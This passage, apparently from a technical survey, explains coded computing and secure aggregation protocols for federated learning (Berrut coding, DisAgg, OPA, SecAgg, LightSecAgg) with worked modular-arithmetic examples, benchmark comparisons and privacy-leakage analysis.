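Fahim and Cadambe's version of LCC has no random blocks, so it provides no privacy. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (Borah, Harshan and Sharma, 2026) adds T Gaussian blocks and bounds the leakage in the same way as Soleymani and colleagues. The method still computes only polynomials, and the number of results it needs rises with the polynomial's degree, as *Basis-Spline Assisted Coded Computing* (2026) points out.

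### Berrut-approximated coding

Neural networks use functions that are not polynomials, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali (2020), in *Berrut Approximated Coded Computing*, handle such functions by accepting approximate answers. They replace LCC's encoding polynomial with a fraction named after the mathematician Berrut. With the blocks X₁, …, X_K at the points β₁, …, β_K, give block i the weight

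w_i(z) = (−1)^i/(z − β_i)

and let u(z) be the weighted average of the blocks, which is the sum of all w_i(z)X_i divided by the sum of all w_i(z). As z approaches β_i, the weight w_i outgrows all the others, so u(β_i) = X_i, as in LCC. The participants apply f to their shares, and the server averages the results with weights of the same form.

Suppose the blocks are 2 and −1 at the points 0.707 and −0.707, and f is ReLU, so the correct answers are 2 and 0. Four participants at the points 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 receive the shares 2.62, 1.56, −0.56 and −1.62, and return 2.62, 1.56, 0 and 0. At 0.707, the server's weights for these results are −3.41, −4.83, 0.83 and −0.59, so the weighted average is −16.49/−8, or 2.06. At −0.707, the same method gives 0.03. If the participant at −0.5 drops out, the server gets 2.15 and −0.07 from the other three.

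The method has no recovery threshold, so the server can decode from any number of results, and more results give a better approximation. According to *Privacy-aware Berrut Approximated Coded Computing applied to general distributed learning* (Martínez-Luaña, Fernández-Veiga and colleagues, 2025), the error falls with the square of the number of results. In a later method that learns how to encode and decode, the error falls with the cube of that number, but the method does not protect privacy.

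The original Berrut method also lacks privacy protection. Martínez-Luaña, Díaz-Redondo and Fernández-Veiga (2024), in *Privacy-aware Berrut Approximated Coded Computing for Federated Learning*, added T Gaussian blocks at separate points and let each participant share its own data with the others. They tested three activation functions (ReLU, sigmoid and swish) and two non-polynomial ways of combining models, including the median. Adding privacy reduced precision only slightly, even with dropouts.

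The method lacks perfect privacy because it adds Gaussian noise to real numbers. The paper attributes this to encoding with fractions of polynomials, but Analog LCC, which also adds Gaussian noise to real numbers, has the same limitation even though it encodes with a polynomial.

The 2025 version extends the method to decentralised learning, in which participants keep their own data and train together. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, variational autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and generate data) and Cox regression, which estimates how long patients survive. Model quality hardly changed, and they kept the leakage to a fraction of one bit per participant. But their measure divides the total leakage by K and is calculated for a single number per block, so the overall leakage could be much larger for data with millions of entries.

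### Finding false results among rounding errors

In a finite field, the checking sums used to find false results are exactly 0 when every result is correct. With floating-point numbers they are almost never exactly 0, so the server has to distinguish false results from rounding errors.

*Robust Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (Borah and Harshan, 2025) uses the discrete Fourier transform to correct false results in Analog LCC. The participants' points are evenly spaced on a circle, so applying the transform to all N results gives the coefficients of the polynomial through them. If the correct polynomial has degree D, the coefficients above D should be 0 apart from rounding errors. A single false result adds the same amount to each of these coefficients, except for a rotation that depends on the participant's point. Dividing one coefficient by the next gives that point, much as dividing two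 checking sums does in LCC. The method can correct as many false results as LCC when there are no rounding errors, but rounding errors change the quotient slightly, so it may match a neighbouring participant's point instead.

Borah and Harshan make the search more reliable by combining the evidence from all positions in the results before deciding whom to exclude. This works because a result usually contains many numbers, and a Byzantine participant's false numbers all come from the same point. Combining the evidence helps most when there are as many Byzantine participants as the code can correct. They also found that colluding attackers can do more damage if some of them return correct results.

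Berrut coding is harder to protect against false results, because its results generally don't lie on a polynomial of limited degree. Borah and Harshan (2026), in *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms*, assign participants the Chebyshev points used in numerically stable LCC. The results are then values of a polynomial plus a small remainder, and a decoder based on the discrete cosine transform can look for false results in the polynomial part. The designer chooses the polynomial's degree, and a higher degree leaves a smaller remainder but fewer coefficients for checking. Their method estimates the number of false results and corrects them, while an earlier method, ApproxIFER, needs to know the number in advance and discards them. Their method does not protect privacy.

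If the server knows which participants are unreliable, it can also choose their points carefully. In exact LCC the choice of points makes no difference to privacy, but in numerically stable LCC some points leak more than others. Borah, Harshan and Sharma considered 21 participants, of whom 12 were unreliable, with K = 3, a function of degree 2, up to three colluders and up to three liars.

Leakage is lowest when the unreliable participants get points 4 and 11 to 21. Eleven of these twelve points are at the middle of the interval or in the half that contains the random blocks, away from the data. For finding false results, the best choice was 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17 and 20, since liars are easier to tell apart from honest participants when their points are not close together.

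Borah, Harshan and Sharma minimise a weighted sum of the leakage and the probability of blaming the wrong participant. But at the highest level of rounding error they tested, every weight on privacy from 0 to 0.8 gave the same placement. This is probably because the leakage was so much smaller than the probability of wrong blame that it hardly affected the sum.

### Coding only the linear parts of a model

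Another way to handle functions that aren't polynomials is to let a trusted machine compute them. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (Yang and Liu, 2026) does this for a DNA model with 15 billion parameters, run in volunteers' web browsers. Each of its 24 layers contains eight subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a short piece of DNA) passes through two of them. The experts hold 96% of the parameters. The volunteers may see these parameters, but not the DNA sequence.

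An expert multiplies its input x by two matrices, W₁ and W₃. It applies a nonlinear function to W₁x, multiplies the result entry by entry with W₃x, and multiplies that product by a third matrix, W₂. A trusted coordinator, which can be the user's own computer, sends shares of x to the volunteers, who multiply them by W₁ and W₃. The coordinator decodes W₁x and W₃x and computes the nonlinear part itself. It then splits the result into new shares, with fresh noise, for the multiplication by W₂. All the coded steps are linear, so the recovery threshold stays at K + T.

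The main experiments use K = T = 1 and N = 3, so any two of the three volunteers can recover x from their shares. With noise R, the three shares are −x + 2R, 0.618x + 0.382R and −0.618x + 1.618R. The second share has the least noise relative to x and leaks about ten times as much as the first.

Without coding, an attack program could identify the token from a single expert input with at least 92% accuracy at every layer. Yang and Liu then trained new attack programs on the shares. In the table, noise is measured relative to the typical size of the data, and attack accuracy is for the first layer, where always guessing the most common token would be 0.5% accurate. The last column compares the model's predictions with and without coding (0 means identical).

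| Noise level | Upper bound on leakage per token | Attack accuracy | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,066 bits | 96% | 0.0028 |
| 100 | 92 bits | 0.8% | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 bits | not tested | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 bits | not tested | 0.0043 |

For comparison, two correct 16-bit implementations of the model differ by 0.0036, so noise of 1,000 causes practically no loss of accuracy. Yang and Liu consider this level private because identifying one of the 4,097 possible tokens takes about 12 bits.

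But a volunteer who wants to know which organism the DNA comes from needs much less information. Without coding, 300 tokens in any order were enough to identify the genome from among six with 92% accuracy. Choosing among six takes 2.6 bits, while a bound of 0.92 bits per token allows up to 276 bits over 300 tokens. Even at a noise level of 10,000, the bound allows 2.7 bits. The true leakage may be far lower, but Yang and Liu did not test this attack on shares.

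With three volunteers simulated on one graphics processor, generating a token took 220 milliseconds with coding and 93 without. The choice of experts can reveal something about the sequence, and hiding it by always using all eight raised the time to 376 milliseconds. Over the internet, the amount of data would matter more. Coding raised the traffic per token from 0.6 to 17.7 megabytes, or to 64.6 if the choice of experts is also hidden. Sending 17.7 megabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 1.4 seconds.

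## Adding secret-shared updates through a committee

In each training round, the server needs only the sum of the updates. LCC shares can be added like ordinary vectors, so participants can compute the sum without revealing any individual update. In DisAgg, the protocol by Mehmood and colleagues, a small random committee adds the shares. This greatly reduces the work for the server and most participants, but each committee member may have to download gigabytes of data.

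### Why the sum of shares is a share of the sum

Suppose two participants encode their updates as polynomials u and v, using the same points for their blocks. The committee member assigned the point α receives u(α) and v(α) and adds them to get the value of u + v at α. At each point assigned to a data block, u + v equals the sum of the two participants' blocks, and its degree is still at most K + T − 1. LCC would produce the same polynomial by encoding the summed update with the summed random blocks. Any K + T summed shares therefore decode to the sum of the updates.

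In the example modulo 11, the first participant shares the blocks 4 and 7 using u(z) = 3z² + 5z + 7. A second participant shares the blocks 2 and 3 using the random number 1, which gives v(z) = 4z² + 9.

| | z = 4 | z = 5 | z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant's share | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Second participant's share | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The Lagrange weights of these points at z = 1 are 10, −15 and 6, so the first block of the sum is 10 × 5 − 15 × 7 + 6 × 1 = −49, or 6 modulo 11. At z = 2 the weights are 6, −8 and 3, so the second block is −23, or 10 modulo 11. Both match the true sums, 4 + 2 = 6 and 7 + 3 = 10.

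All share holders must add up the same set of updates. If the second participant's share never reached the holder at 6, that holder would send 2 instead of 1, and the server would decode 1 and 2 instead of 6 and 10. With only three sums, the server could not detect the error.

### FastSecAgg

According to *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026), secure aggregation protocols apply Shamir's scheme either to random masks or to the updates themselves. In *FastSecAgg*, Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) shared the updates among all N participants. The participants exchange keys, send each other encrypted shares through the server, and then return the sums of the shares they received.

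Kadhe and colleagues used a sharing scheme they designed for fast decoding. It puts the secrets, some random numbers and some zeros into a list of N numbers and applies a Fourier transform over a finite field. Each participant gets one entry of the result. In their example with 30 participants, the list contains 4 secrets, 16 random numbers and 10 zeros. The positions of the zeros ensure that the shares form a grid in which every row and column adds up to 0. If a row is missing one share, the server can calculate it from the others. That may leave a column with only one gap, which the server can then fill too.

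The grid cannot handle every pattern of dropouts. Four missing shares at the corners of a rectangle leave two gaps in each affected row and column, which the server cannot fill. LCC with K = 4 and T = 16 could decode from any 20 of the 30 shares. Kadhe and colleagues accept the grid's weakness because phones drop out by chance, while colluders act deliberately. Their scheme therefore guarantees privacy against any T colluders but is designed to tolerate only random dropouts.

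It also makes the shares longer. To tolerate 10% of the participants colluding and 9.5% dropping out, Kadhe and colleagues set K to 0.2N. With the same limits, LCC allows a K of about 0.8N, so its shares are a quarter as long.

Sharing with everyone also requires about N² encrypted shares, or 10 billion for 100,000 participants. This number would be the same with LCC.

### DisAgg round by round

DisAgg sends shares only to a committee. Write C for the number of its members, who take the place of the N shareholders in earlier sections. A training round has three steps:

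1. The server invites random participants and sends them the protocol's parameters. It continues once N of them have replied with public keys for encryption.
2. The server picks C of the N participants at random as the committee, and passes the committee's keys to the others and the others' keys to the committee. The others train the model, convert their updates to field elements and use LCC to make C shares of d/K elements each. They encrypt each share for one committee member and upload all of them to the server. Committee members contribute no update of their own in this round.
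3. Once enough participants have uploaded their shares, the server forwards them to the committee. Each member decrypts its shares, adds them up and returns a single vector of d/K elements. The server decodes the sum of the updates from the first K + T vectors.

After the key exchange, an ordinary participant sends one message and can disconnect. If it drops out before sending it, its update is missing from the sum, but nobody has to correct for its absence.

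In Mehmood and colleagues' largest timed experiment, 100,000 participants each had an update of 100,000 entries, with C = 830 and K = 500. Each participant uploads 830 shares of 200 elements, for a total of 1.66 times the length of its update. The server forwards about 83 million shares instead of 10 billion.

### How large the committee has to be

A random committee may contain too many colluders or too many members who drop out. The number of colluders follows the hypergeometric distribution because members are drawn without replacement. The probability of exactly x colluders is the number of ways to choose x of the colluders, times the number of ways to choose the remaining members from everyone else, divided by the number of possible committees. For example, if two of ten participants collude and the committee has three members, eight of the 120 possible committees contain both colluders,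 so a scheme with T = 1 would fail with probability 1/15.

Mehmood and colleagues choose the parameters so that the probability of T or more committee members colluding and the probability of fewer than K + T members answering are each below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. They then search over committee sizes to find a suitable C for a given K.

Suppose 10% of 10,000 participants collude, 10% drop out, and the committee has C = 461 members. To make failures as rare as required, T has to be 97, and the server can count on only 365 answers, so K can be at most 365 − 97 = 268. If every committee had the average 46 colluders and 46 dropouts, K could be as high as 369. Mehmood and colleagues use K = 250 with a committee of this size.

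The safety margins grow only with the square root of C, so larger committees are more efficient. With C = 220, K is 100, or 45% of the committee, compared with 54% for C = 461.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024), in *OPA*, use a simpler bound for their own committee-based protocol. If a fraction g of the participants collude, the probability that their fraction of the committee reaches g + t is at most

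e^(−2t²C).

With 1% colluders and 1% dropouts, the reported probability that the two groups together exceed one third of a 50-member committee is at most 0.00005. This may be too high for long training runs, since it allows a failure probability of up to 5% over a thousand rounds. With 10% colluders and 10% dropouts, the committee needs about 780 members for the same bound to fall below 2⁻⁴⁰.

### What DisAgg assumes about the server

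Mehmood and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. They call the protocol's security information-theoretic, meaning that it holds against unlimited computing power. This is true of the shares held by up to T committee members, but all the encrypted shares pass through the server, so a server that could break the encryption could rebuild every update. Kadhe and colleagues, whose protocol also sends encrypted shares through the server, claim only computational security for the protocol as a whole.

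A dishonest server could pick its accomplices for the committee. To prevent this, Mehmood and colleagues suggest that everyone derive the committee from a public source of randomness. The server also relays the public keys, so it could replace the committee's keys with its own unless participants have another way to check them.

A dishonest server could also learn one participant's update by asking for two different sums. In the example modulo 11, it could tell the holders at 4, 5 and 6 to add both updates and three other holders to add only the first. It would decode (6, 10) and (4, 7), and their difference is the second participant's update, (2, 3).

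Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou block this attack by letting each honest committee member answer only once per round and setting a high enough reconstruction threshold. The T colluders can help with both sums, but each sum also needs K honest answers. If 2K is larger than C − T, there are too few honest members to complete both.

However, when each polynomial holds many blocks, an incomplete second sum can also leak information. In the example with C = 461, K = 250 and T = 97, the server needs answers from 250 honest members for the first sum. The other 114 honest members could add up shares for a set of updates that excludes the target's. Combined with the colluders' shares, their answers reveal 114 linear combinations of the target's 250 blocks. As with ordinary ramp schemes, that may be enough to recover small entries in full.

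*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes attacks that work even if the aggregation is perfectly secure. For instance, the server sends the target the real model and everyone else a model designed to produce updates of zero, so the sum is the target's update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) argues, however, that such active attacks can be detected or prevented. As one defence, participants can include in their encrypted messages a fingerprint of the model they received, so that committee members can refuse to sum updates to different models.

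### One-Shot Private Aggregation

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's protocol, One-Shot Private Aggregation (OPA), gives the committee much less work. Each participant draws a short random seed, expands it into a mask as long as the update, and sends the masked update straight to the server. The participant secret-shares only the seed with the committee. The seed has 2,048 field elements, regardless of the update's length.

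OPA expands each seed into a mask, and the mask made from the sum of two seeds is almost exactly the sum of their masks. The committee members therefore add their shares of the seeds, and the server decodes the summed seed, expands it once, and subtracts the resulting mask from the sum of the masked updates.

A participant expands a seed into a mask by multiplying it by a public matrix and rounding off the last digits of each entry of the result. The rounding prevents anyone who knows enough entries of a mask from solving linear equations for the seed, but it can introduce an error of 1 each time two masks are added. Participants scale up their updates beforehand so that the server can round these errors away.

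In Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's main benchmark, run on a laptop processor, the server took 0.31 seconds to aggregate inputs from 1,000 participants, but each input was a single number. For an update with 100,000 entries, expanding one seed takes about 205 million multiplications, and the server also has to add up everyone's masked updates. DisAgg uses no masks, and its server only has to decode the committee's sums.

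### Timed and modelled speedups

Mehmood and colleagues simulated both protocols on one machine with an Intel Xeon Gold 5220 processor and 128 GB of memory, running up to 30 processes in parallel. They measured computation time but estimated communication time by dividing the amount of data by assumed bandwidths. They assumed that phones on 5G upload at 2 megabytes per second and download at 20 megabytes per second, and that the server has a bandwidth of 25 gigabytes per second.

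The table shows one round with 100,000 participants and 100,000 parameters. Figures for participants and committee members are averages per person.

| | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Participant's communication (estimated) | 6.9 s | 13.6 s |
| Committee member's communication (estimated) | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Participant's computation (timed) | 27.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Committee member's computation (timed) | 0.2 s | 18.8 s |
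| Server's computation (timed) | 211.2 s | 8.9 s |
| Total | 298.3 s | 65.3 s |

DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast overall, mainly because the server had little to compute. A company running federated learning could spread the server's work over many machines. If that made the server's computing time negligible in both protocols, DisAgg would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

The advantage was also smaller for short updates. With 1,000 parameters, DisAgg was 10% faster than OPA, and with 10,000 it was 3.2 times as fast. A training round for the language model DistilBERT, with 297,000 trainable parameters, took 76 seconds with DisAgg, 74 without any protection and 362 with OPA. For an image model with 266,000 parameters, the times were 193, 161 and 468 seconds, respectively.

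Slow connections hurt DisAgg more than OPA. When 40% of participants had 4G instead of 5G, DisAgg was still 10 to 30% faster than OPA, but when those participants had 3G, DisAgg was 20 to 30% slower. The server can set a deadline and treat the slowest participants as dropouts. In an image-classification test in which 10% of participants had 3G, excluding them made DisAgg 1.37 times as fast as OPA over 30 rounds but lowered accuracy by about 1.5%.

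Mehmood and colleagues calculated their largest speedups from a model rather than measuring them by running the protocols. They put assumed bandwidths and processor speeds into formulas for the amount of work, and gave each protocol its best committee size. For up to a million participants and a million parameters, they estimate that DisAgg is 3.1 to 29.8 times as fast as OPA.

These predictions depend on packing many blocks into each polynomial. With K = 1 in both protocols, the predicted speedup ranges from 0.03 to 2.15, so in the worst case DisAgg would take more than 30 times as long as OPA.

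### The committee's download

Each committee member receives a share of d/K elements from every participant, or about Nd/K elements in total. With a million participants, a million parameters, K = 1,331 and 128-bit elements, the total is just over 12 gigabytes per round. Even at 20 megabytes per second, the download takes ten minutes. In OPA, the length of the seed replaces d, so a committee member downloads only about 32 megabytes.

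The true figure for DisAgg may be higher. Mehmood and colleagues combine K = 1,331 with a committee of 1,607, but they also assume that 20% of participants drop out. On average, only 1,286 committee members would then answer, which is too few to decode even without protection against colluders.

A larger committee allows a larger K, which shrinks each member's download. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that the 12 gigabytes could fall to about 269 megabytes while DisAgg stayed three times as fast as OPA. But a download of that size implies a K of about 59,000. If 30% of the committee may collude or drop out, the committee needs at least 85,000 members, and every participant has to encrypt a separate share for each member.

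In a smaller timed experiment, with 10,000 participants and 10,000 parameters, enlarging the committee from 220 to 551 cut the download from 16 to 5.2 megabytes but also reduced the speedup over OPA from 3 times to 1.18 times.

Shorter field elements would be a simpler improvement. Mehmood and colleagues say that 128-bit elements meet the security requirements of Shamir's scheme, but both Shamir's scheme and LCC are perfectly private in any field with enough elements for the participants' points. Beyond that, the field only has to be large enough to hold the sum. The sum of a million 32-bit numbers fits in 52 bits, so a 64-bit prime would halve the download. Mehmood and colleagues propose a similar change for future work, packing two entries of the update into each 128-bit element.

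DisAgg's timings may already assume elements shorter than 128 bits. In the experiment with 100,000 participants, 128-bit elements would mean a download of about 320 megabytes, which takes 16 seconds at 20 megabytes per second, but the table lists 3.7 seconds. With the 16-second download, DisAgg would be about 3.8 times as fast as OPA instead of 4.6 times.

### What the sum can still reveal

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates in a round, but the server may be able to work them out by comparing rounds. Suppose each of three participants has nearly the same update in several successive rounds, as can happen when training is almost finished. For one entry of the update, the server learns that the first and second participants' values add to 7, the second and third's to 9, and the first and third's to 8. The only solution is 3, 4 and 5. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points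 out that a server can also make the updates repeat by sending out the same model in consecutive rounds.

The server can try the same with any number of participants. Each round gives one equation for each entry of the update, and the server can solve for everyone's update once it has as many independent equations as participants. If the updates change a little between rounds, the solution is approximate.

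Hiding who took part in each round may not keep individual updates private. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) describes an attack that uses only the summed updates and the statistics that federated learning systems already collect on how often each participant took part over certain periods. With up to thousands of participants, the attack recovered exactly who had taken part in which rounds, and then used this to recover their individual updates.

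One defence is to restrict which participants' updates the server may combine. Ulukus and colleagues describe a selection method, Multi-RoundSecAgg, that protects individual updates over all rounds. It is also designed to give participants equal chances to take part and to keep the number per round high, because small rounds slow down training. The simplest rule puts participants into fixed pairs and always selects both or neither. The server can then learn at most the sum of a pair's updates, however many rounds it observes. If one member of a pair drops out, the other's update has to be left out too.

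A sum contains information about the people in the data even when nobody can separate it into individual contributions. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), several institutions jointly compute a few patterns that summarise their donors' immune cells, and secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution. But the published patterns tend to fit those donors better than other people, so someone who has a person's measurements can check how well the patterns fit those measurements and guess whether that person was a donor.

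*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures this kind of leakage as the information that the sums from all rounds contain about one participant's data. The privacy proofs for secure aggregation show only that the server learns nothing beyond the sums, so they place no limit on this leakage.

### Adding noise for differential privacy

Differential privacy does provide such a limit. A calculation is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes O,

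Pr[result from D is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result from D′ is in O] + δ.

When ε is small and δ is tiny, the result is almost as likely without the record as with it, so nobody can learn much about that record from it. Repeating the calculation weakens the guarantee, but a designer can work out by how much and set a limit for the whole training run.

The usual method is to add Gaussian noise to the sum. If participants don't trust the server to do this, each can add enough noise to protect its own update. But with 1,000 participants, the noise in the sum then has a standard deviation about 32 times as large as if a trusted server had added it once.

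Secure aggregation avoids most of this noise. Each participant adds noise with only 1/N of the required variance. This is too little to protect an individual update, but nobody sees individual updates, and the variances add up to the required amount in the sum. Participants have to add the noise before sharing, so it must consist of whole numbers. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) uses a discrete version of the Gaussian distribution, which gives nearly the same guarantee if the scale factor is large enough. Another option, listed in the survey *SoK* (2026), is Skellam noise, the difference between two Poisson-distributed random numbers.

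Colluders know their own noise and can subtract it. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the direct remedy, in which everyone adds enough noise that the honest participants' share is sufficient alone. If only 8 of 16 participants are honest, this doubles the variance of the noise in the sum. In an image-classification test with 16 participants, accuracy fell as the assumed number of honest participants decreased. Generating the noise jointly, so that nobody knew any part of it, was as accurate as having a trusted party add it. Dropouts cause a similar problem in DisAgg, because their noise is missing from the sum.

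Alternatively, the parties that add up the shares can add the noise. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold shares of the updates. Each server draws noise with half the required variance and secret-shares it with the others. The servers then add these noise shares to their shares of the sum before anyone decodes it. If one server subtracts its own noise, the other two have still added enough. A DisAgg committee could do the same with LCC shares, and dropouts among ordinary participants would no longer affect the amount of noise. But committee members would have to send shares of their noise to one another before returning their sums.

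Some projects leave out the noise because it can make a model much less accurate. *FPLIER* (2026), a method for analysing biomedical data across institutions, relies on secure aggregation alone and uses experiments to find settings that seem safe. Such experiments can show only that the tested attacks fail, while differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from the result.

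## Sharing masks so that dropouts do not block the sum

In DisAgg, participants secret-share the update itself, so they can't start sharing until they finish training. In several other protocols, each participant adds a random mask to its update, and secret sharing only helps the server remove the masks from the sum. Participants can prepare the masks in advance, but masks from those who drop out may remain in the sum.

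### SecAgg's cancelling masks

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) introduced the SecAgg protocol. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret seed, a short random number, and both expand it with a pseudorandom generator into the same mask of d elements. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up all the masked updates, and only the sum of the updates remains.

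If a participant drops out before uploading, the masks it had in common with the others no longer cancel. Every participant therefore uses Shamir's scheme in advance to distribute shares of its private key among the others. The remaining participants send the server their shares of the missing participant's key. The server reconstructs the key, uses it to compute the seeds, expands them into the leftover masks, and removes those masks from the sum.

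This repair could expose a participant that was slow rather than offline. If the participant's masked update arrived after the server had rebuilt the masks, the server could subtract them and read the update. Each participant therefore adds another mask, generated from a private seed that it also secret-shares. For each participant, the survivors help the server rebuild either the key or the private seed, but never both.

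For example, suppose three participants have the updates 4, 7 and 2 modulo 11. The pairwise masks are 5 for participants 1 and 2, 8 for 1 and 3, and 3 for 2 and 3. Participants 2 and 3 have the private masks 10 and 4. Participant 2 uploads 7 + 10 − 5 + 3 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11, and participant 3 uploads 2 + 4 − 8 − 3 = −5, which is 6. Participant 1 drops out, so the server's total is 4 + 6 = 10. The server subtracts the two private masks and adds back the 5 and 8 that participants 2 and 3 subtracted. The result is 10 − 14 + 13 = 9, which is the sum of the updates 7 and 2.

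The server had to rebuild four masks because of one dropout. In general it needs one private mask for each of the N − S survivors, and one pairwise mask for each combination of a dropout and a survivor, which makes

(S + 1)(N − S)

masks of d elements each. With 200 participants and 20 dropouts, that is 3,780 masks. With 2,000 participants and 200 dropouts it is 361,800, almost a hundred times as many.

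SecAgg puts a much smaller load on the participants because the keys and seeds they share are short. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), it less than doubles the communication and tolerates up to a third of the devices dropping out midway.

*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduced the server's work with a protocol now known as SecAgg+. Each participant exchanges masks and key shares only with a small random set of neighbours, whose number grows with log N, so the server's work grows in proportion to dN·log N instead of dN². However, the guarantees become probabilistic, since a participant may by chance get too many neighbours who collude or drop out. The server also still has to rebuild more masks when more participants drop out.

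### LightSecAgg

So, He and colleagues (2021), in *LightSecAgg*, gave up pairwise masks, so that the server has to rebuild only one mask however many participants drop out. A round has four steps:

1. Before or during training, each participant draws a random mask of d field elements and cuts it into K blocks. It adds T random blocks, encodes them all into N shares of d/K elements, and sends one share, encrypted, to each of the others.
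2. After training, it adds the mask to its update and uploads the result.
3. The server announces whose masked updates have arrived. Everyone still online adds up their shares of those participants' masks and returns the total, which has d/K elements.
4. The server decodes the sum of the masks from any K + T of these totals and subtracts it from the sum of the masked updates.

So and colleagues illustrate the protocol with three participants and K = T = S = 1. To share a mask z, a participant draws a random number r and gives participants 1, 2 and 3 the shares r − z, r + 2z and r + z. Suppose the updates are the same as before, participant 2 draws z = 6 and r = 3, and participant 3 draws z = 8 and r = 7. Participant 2 then uploads 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and participant 3 uploads 2 + 8 = 10.

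Participant 1 drops out again. Participant 2 adds its shares of the two masks, 15 and 23, to get 38, which is 5 modulo 11. Participant 3 adds 9 and 15 to get 24, which is 2 modulo 11. The difference between these totals, 5 − 2 = 3, is the sum of the masks. The masked updates add up to 12, so the sum of the updates is 12 − 3 = 9, as before.

LightSecAgg also protects slow participants without a second mask. If participant 1's masked update arrives late, it stays unreadable, because the totals in step 3 contain no shares of participant 1's mask.

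The server needs K + T totals and may have to do without S participants, so the parameters must satisfy

K + T ≤ N − S.

K must be at least 1, so the protocol works whenever T + S is less than N. With 200 participants, 100 colluders and 60 dropouts, for example, K can be at most 40. When T + S is less than N, the protocol tolerates any set of S dropouts, while SecAgg+ tolerates most such sets but not all.

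So and colleagues call their code a T-private MDS code, which means that any K + T shares are enough to decode and any T shares reveal nothing. LCC meets both conditions, and they cite it as one way to build the code. Other linear codes also work, such as the one in the example, where the mask is the slope of a line. LCC would instead make the mask the line's value at a chosen point. LCC's advantage over such codes is that participants can evaluate polynomials on their shares, but LightSecAgg only requires them to add shares.

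As in any ramp scheme, a server that colludes with more than T participants learns some linear combinations of the shared blocks. Here the blocks come from a random mask, and the server also holds the masked update, so it can subtract to get the same combinations of the update's blocks.

An earlier scheme by Zhao and Sun also let the server recover the total mask in one step, but it relied on a trusted third party to prepare randomness for every possible set of surviving participants. With 20 participants, T = 10 and K = 4, their scheme needs 604,680 random blocks by So and colleagues' formula, compared with 280 for LightSecAgg.

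### LightSecAgg's speed and memory use

So and colleagues ran LightSecAgg, SecAgg and SecAgg+ on up to 200 small Amazon cloud machines with connections of 320 megabits per second. The table shows the time for one training round with 200 participants, T = 100 and an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters. The figures in brackets are for the recovery phase, when the server removes the masks. All three protocols prepared their masks during training.

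| Dropouts | SecAgg | SecAgg+ | LightSecAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,030 s (911 s) | 464 s (379 s) | 123 s (41 s) |
| 30% | 1,614 s (1,501 s) | 521 s (437 s) | 127 s (41 s) |
| 50% | 2,199 s (2,087 s) | 582 s (497 s) | 283 s (65 s) |

The largest speedups, 12.7 times over SecAgg and 4.1 times over SecAgg+, are at 30% dropouts. At 50%, they fall to 7.8 and 2.1 times. So and colleagues found that K = 40 worked best at the lower dropout rates, but at 50% they had to use K = 1, which makes every share as long as the mask. Strictly, even K = 1 is too large for 100 dropouts, because the server would need 101 totals and there are only 100 survivors to send them.

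The speedup also depends on the model and the network. For EfficientNet-B0, an image model with 5.3 million parameters, LightSecAgg was only 3.4 times as fast as SecAgg and 1.7 times as fast as SecAgg+, because training took up most of the round. With the smaller classifier and connections of 98 megabits per second, typical of 4G, it was 8.5 and 2.9 times as fast, respectively.

With 30% dropouts, preparing masks during training shortened the round from 145 to 127 seconds. The saving was limited because training took only 23 seconds, while preparation took 69. Preparing the masks hours earlier would save more time. Participants would then need only 53 seconds after training to upload their updates and help remove the masks, compared with about 1,510 seconds for SecAgg and 448 for SecAgg+.

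Each mask can be used for only one update, since using it twice would reveal the difference between the two updates. If rounds follow one another without a break, participants have to prepare and share new masks each time.

Each participant also has to store its own mask and a share of every other participant's mask, a total of (1 + N/K)·d elements. With K = 40, this is six times the length of the update, or about 29 megabytes for the smaller classifier at four bytes per element. With K = 1, it is 201 times the length, or 970 megabytes. SecAgg's stored shares are negligible by comparison.

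LightSecAgg can also sum updates from different rounds. In asynchronous federated learning, participants train at their own pace, and the server changes the model whenever it has collected enough updates. SecAgg's masks don't work here, because participants don't know in advance whose updates will be summed together. With LightSecAgg, participants label each share with its round and later add up the shares the server requests. In a test on small colour photographs, LightSecAgg reached almost the same accuracy as FedBuff, an asynchronous method that relies on secure hardware to protect the updates.

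In 2026, Mehmood and colleagues compared LightSecAgg with newer protocols, using updates of 1,000 and 10,000 entries. DisAgg was the fastest, and its time per round grew most slowly as participants joined, with OPA close behind. LightSecAgg was slower partly because each participant sends a share to every other participant instead of to a small committee.

Mehmood and colleagues also found that excluding the time spent computing masks barely changed LightSecAgg's total time. Preparation was the longest phase in the 2021 experiments, but those used updates more than a hundred times as long, and their preparation time included sending the shares as well as computing them.

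### Turbo-Aggregate

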